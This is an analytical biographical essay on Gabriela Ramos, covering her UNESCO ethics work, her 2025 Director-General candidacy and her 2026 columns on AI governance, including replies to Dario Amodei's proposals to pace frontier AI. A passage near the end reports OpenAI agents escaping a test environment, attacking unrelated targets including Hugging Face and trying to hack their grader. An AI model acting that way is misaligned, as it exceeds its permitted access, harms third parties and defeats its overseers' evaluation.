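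Ramos was in post for the mandate, the drafting and the May negotiation, but she left before the standard was adopted. The MWC Barcelona biography calls her the architect of this standard too. She has a better claim to that description here than for the AI standard, because the whole formal process up to the final draft fell within her term. However, outside experts wrote the draft, and Dafna Feinholz, the sector's director of bioethics, presented the finished text with Azoulay and Brito.

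### Racism and solar radiation modification

Ramos launched the Global Forum against Racism and Discrimination, an annual meeting in which, by her account, 80 countries take part. She also describes a smaller network of 25 committed public officials. Her staff looked at whether a state had the right laws, had institutions able to enforce them, and spent money on education and awareness. She decided against documenting abuses country by country because she thought it would turn into finger-pointing.

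This is close to the OECD's method of comparing policies, and it makes attending easier for governments. But a country can score well for effort while discrimination there stays the same or gets worse.

With support from the Ford Foundation, the sector also used AI to analyse media coverage of discrimination around the world. Ramos reported that race was the ground in 38 per cent of the cases, gender in 33 per cent and ethnic origin in 20 per cent, and that 18 per cent involved physical violence. She found it more revealing that individuals were responsible for 60 per cent of the incidents, while the other 40 per cent were systemic. The figures reflect what journalists cover, which probably favours violent or famous cases over less visible ones, such as a landlord not returning calls.

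Ramos did much less work on solar radiation modification, which covers proposals to cool the planet by reflecting more sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. In a December 2023 podcast listed by the Carnegie Council, she called for more research into all aspects of it, including its effects on society. Her position is contested, since some opponents fear that research will make it easier for a government to go ahead. In 2025 she described UNESCO as a global leader in the ethics of subjects including geoengineering (the wider field), AI, synthetic biology and quantum computing. She gave this generous description while campaigning to run the organisation.

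## The 2025 candidacy, later roles and writing on AI

Ramos was running UNESCO's social and human sciences sector when Mexico nominated her to lead the organisation. Azoulay was near the end of her second four-year term and could not stand again.

### The race for Director-General

A member state must propose each candidate, who then submits a vision statement and answers questions from the Executive Board. The Board later chooses a nominee by secret ballot for the General Conference to appoint. Governments cast the votes, and they may consider regional loyalties and favours owed in other elections as well as the candidates' programmes.

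The UK National Commission for UNESCO dates the formal announcement of the three candidates to 27 March 2025. Ramos's rivals were Khaled El-Enany, an Egyptologist and former Egyptian minister of tourism and antiquities, and Firmin Edouard Matoko of Congo, a long-serving UNESCO official who had also been an Assistant Director-General. All three gave public interviews on 9 April, during the Board's session in Paris. The commission's notice also dates the nomination to April, but the Board did not choose a nominee until October.

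Ramos campaigned on "inclusion, innovation and impact", terms that would suit almost any candidate for a senior UN job. Her record was more distinctive and included the AI Recommendation, the readiness assessments and a sector whose budget had more than doubled. But all of that came from one part of UNESCO, which was not its best known. El-Enany had spent his career in antiquities, which gave him an advantage on heritage, the subject most people associate with the organisation.

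Ramos withdrew in August 2025, before the Board voted, leaving El-Enany and Matoko as the candidates. The Board nominated El-Enany in October, and the General Conference appointed him in November.

### Roles since UNESCO

Ramos has co-chaired the Taskforce on Inequality and Social-related Financial Disclosures (TISFD) since September 2024, for about a year alongside her UNESCO job. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where she is a research affiliate, also lists her as a senior fellow of the Institute for Artificial Intelligence Policy and Strategy, a think tank that works on the risks of advanced AI, and as a member of Danone's mission committee. It gives no starting dates for these three roles. She also wrote the economics chapter in *The AI Revolution*, a Springer Nature book edited by Nicholas Fairfax and Max Rangeley. In July 2026 she received an honorary doctorate from the University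 of Wales Trinity Saint David.

The French food company Danone has a mission committee because it has the legal status of *société à mission*, which France gives to companies that write social and environmental aims into their statutes. The committee monitors whether Danone keeps to those aims.

TISFD is still writing a framework for companies to report on inequality and other social issues. The precedent is climate reporting, for which an earlier taskforce published voluntary recommendations in 2017 on how companies should disclose the financial risks they face from climate change. Several governments, including Britain's, later made such reporting compulsory.

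TISFD's subject is harder to measure than carbon dioxide emissions, which an accountant can add up in tonnes across companies. No single unit covers low pay, dangerous work and discrimination. The taskforce has to decide which of these a company should report, whether to include its suppliers' workers as well as its own, and what investors should do with the information. For example, a retailer that pays very low wages may harm its workers and may also lose money because they keep leaving. Investors have an obvious reason to care about the lost money, while Ramos's Inclusive Growth programme at the OECD was more concerned with the workers.

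The main weakness of Business for Inclusive Growth, the coalition Ramos launched in 2019, was that its members were hard to compare because they chose their own projects. A common framework could fix this, but companies will be free to ignore the framework too unless regulators adopt it.

### Early articles on AI

Ramos has made most of her public arguments about AI in columns for Project Syndicate, which distributes opinion articles to newspapers around the world. The first, "AI in the Common Interest", appeared on 26 December 2022, less than a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. She wrote it with Mariana Mazzucato, an economist known for arguing that governments should actively shape innovation. According to Project Syndicate's summary, they called for stronger governance of a sector that "can no longer be left to its own devices". Ramos was then in charge of implementing UNESCO's voluntary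 Recommendation.

In March 2026 Ramos responded to the US defence department's recent designation of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, as a "supply-chain risk". The department normally reserves this label for foreign entities that it considers a threat to national security. Anthropic had insisted on safeguards against the use of its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and it sued over the designation. In *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI*, Ramos set aside Anthropic's motives and argued that when a private company has to insist on basic ethical limits, the institutions meant to protect the public have failed.

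She puts much of the blame on competition for investment. A handful of American companies dominate the most advanced AI, and governments are reluctant to impose rules that might drive them away. She cites the international AI summits, which began as a way to cooperate on governing the technology. Coverage of the 2025 summit in Paris concentrated on the investment France had secured, and for Ramos the defining image of India's summit in February 2026 was Prime Minister Narendra Modi surrounded by technology executives. The criticism is fair, though a year earlier she had cited good attendance at UNESCO's own AI forum as a sign of success.

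She was more positive about India's digital public infrastructure, which she held up as a model for other countries, naming the Aadhaar biometric identity system and the Unified Payments Interface for instant bank transfers. Aadhaar is an odd choice for an article that also calls for firm prohibitions on mass surveillance and on taking data without consent. It holds the fingerprints and iris scans of more than a billion people, and privacy campaigners challenged it in India's Supreme Court, which upheld it with restrictions in 2018.

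### Procurement and legal personhood

The main practical proposal in the March article is to use public procurement, or government purchasing, which Ramos puts at roughly 13 per cent of GDP in OECD countries. A ministry buying an AI system could require the supplier to test it for safety before deployment, explain how its algorithm works, keep the data inside the country and give people a way to challenge harmful decisions. Only companies that met ethical standards would win contracts.

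A government can act on the idea without waiting for an international agreement or, in many cases, a new law. But the 13 per cent includes roads, medicines and weapons, so it is a poor measure of governments' influence over AI companies, and a small country's education ministry is not an important customer for OpenAI.

The dispute that opens her article is a bigger difficulty. The Pentagon was also using its power as a customer, but against a company because it had safeguards. Procurement helps buyers get what they want, so it makes AI more ethical only if they want that. Ramos does say that procurement is not enough and that legislation must follow. A law would at least bind the ministry as well as the supplier, if parliament were willing to pass one.

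She counts a ban on legal personhood for AI systems among the most consequential steps a government could take, because responsibility would then always rest with a person or an institution. UNESCO's Recommendation contains the same idea. The ban is a sensible precaution, but "most consequential" seems too strong. AI systems do not generally have legal personality now, so a ban would mostly stop legislators from mistakenly granting it later. It also would not settle which person or company is responsible. If a hospital uses a diagnostic system that one company built on top of another company's model, and the system misses a tumour, the hospital and both companies could still blame each other under such a ban.

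Ramos recommends adapting smaller open-source models to local languages and needs, rather than having every country build its own large ones. She notes that the cost of AI applications has fallen by as much as 90 per cent in recent years. This is good advice for a government with a limited budget, but following it would not give that government any say over the most powerful models, which its citizens will probably use anyway.

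For those, she supports binding law and defends the European Union's AI Act against critics who find it bureaucratic. She points out that drug companies must meet safety standards before releasing a medicine and that builders must certify that a bridge is sound. The comparison works well for software that screens job applicants but is weaker for the most advanced models. Engineers know what load a bridge must bear, while AI developers have no equally reliable way to predict what a new model will do.

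Her next column, *Governments should govern AI, not own it*, appeared in Arab News on 17 July 2026. She probably wrote it with Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister of digital transformation, since Arab News has a joint author page from the same date, *Gabriela Ramos and Emilija Stojmenova Duh*. The column opens with two excuses that governments give for doing little: that they do not understand AI systems well enough to intervene, and that it is too soon to justify meaningful action. In response, it calls for independent and proactive institutions, including regulators.

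UNESCO's readiness assessments were partly a response to the first excuse, because they identify the skills a ministry lacks. The second excuse became harder to defend two months later, when the head of a leading AI company asked for limits on his own industry.

### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei argued that companies must increase the capabilities of AI models more slowly so that safety work has time to keep up.

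He gave two reasons. Since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and apps. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

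His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic immediately committed to this and asked governments to require it of the other companies. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

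Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He said he had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so safety researchers would have had little to study. He thinks current models are very informative, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

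### Ramos's reply and a harsher one

Ramos (2026) responded within days in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, fairly describing the proposal as a slowdown until developers can credibly control their models' behaviour. She added that Amodei was not alone, since Demis Hassabis had stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind the month before to focus on broader questions, including governance. Hassabis and his team were working on an oversight body, a public-private partnership that would set standards.

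She then compared Amodei's essay with earlier calls by AI leaders for a pause, especially the 2023 appeal. The comparison is wrong because Amodei rejected the 2023 pause in that essay and did not ask for a new one. In November, Amodei (2026) was blunter, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The newspaper may have chosen the word "pause" for the title of Ramos's article, but she also uses it in the text.

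The caption under the article's photograph, whoever wrote it, contains a better objection. It says that Amodei's response is a step in the right direction but could have no effect if the US government keeps rejecting regulation. This does not apply to his first step, because Anthropic did not need a law to let evaluators in, and by November it had begun working with them. A White House accord had also advocated similar steps for the whole industry. Still, a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can presumably stop doing so.

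The objection is much stronger against the other two steps. Rival companies that agree to limit their own progress may face problems under competition law, and only governments can negotiate with China. But Amodei had said that some of the coordination between companies would be legally difficult and need government support, so the caption describes a real obstacle to his plan rather than a mistake in it.

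By the end of November, Ramos and Amodei were closer in their views than the title of her column suggests. Amodei's second essay outlined legislation based on five principles. It would require companies to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and give embedded evaluators access. It would also set speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own development completely, and slow the pace at the frontier overall. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported his warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. Ramos had made much the same point in March. It is unclear whether Congress will act. Legislation has largely stalled, and although the Democrats who take control in January want a bill, the White House may resist it.

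Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks the slowdown is far too small. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. After reading the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Anthropic had promised that for 14 days after training each new frontier model, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely powerful AI. The six waits would total 12 weeks, but the real delay would be shorter because Anthropic could continue this research with its older models.

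Amodei was fair to call the waiting period a small first step and an experiment, but Häggström's criticism is more serious than the one in the caption. Congress could make Amodei's plan law and still leave the slowdown at two weeks.

Ramos returned to the subject on 12 November in The Business Times of Singapore, under a headline about technology companies deciding alone which AI risks the public will bear. According to the photo caption, the sector's multi-trillion-dollar companies and Elon Musk, its first trillionaire, pay nowhere near their fair share of tax.

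### Changes in her position

Throughout these articles, from 2022 onwards, Ramos holds that AI companies need outside supervision, but she has come to ask for more compulsion. In her 2025 interview she defended voluntary standards, arguing that governments cannot be forced to act and that willing countries should go first. In March 2026 she called for prohibitions, mandatory safety tests and the capacity to enforce them, and described governments as being pushed into a race to the bottom.

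Her change of job may explain part of this. An Assistant Director-General works for the governments she would be criticising, and a candidate for Director-General needs their votes. Her two views are also compatible, since she was talking about international agreements in 2025 and mostly about national law in 2026.

The risks Ramos describes in the March article are mainly things that people and institutions do with AI: surveillance, profiling, political manipulation, taking data without consent and making harmful decisions by algorithm. When she warned there about losing control, she meant countries losing control over how new technologies are used, whereas Amodei means developers losing control of their systems. By September she was discussing that risk too, opening her column with the OpenAI incident. She does not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks in the March article. She also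 leaves out AI's effect on jobs, which is more surprising given her years of work on inequality and women's employment.

These omissions matter because her remedies suit some risks better than others. Clear liability works for a wrongly refused loan, since the bank can pay compensation afterwards, but few companies could pay for damage on the scale Amodei describes. Safety tests before deployment would come too late for agents that escape while their developer is still evaluating them, as OpenAI's did. Amodei's embedded evaluators would at least be inside the company by then.
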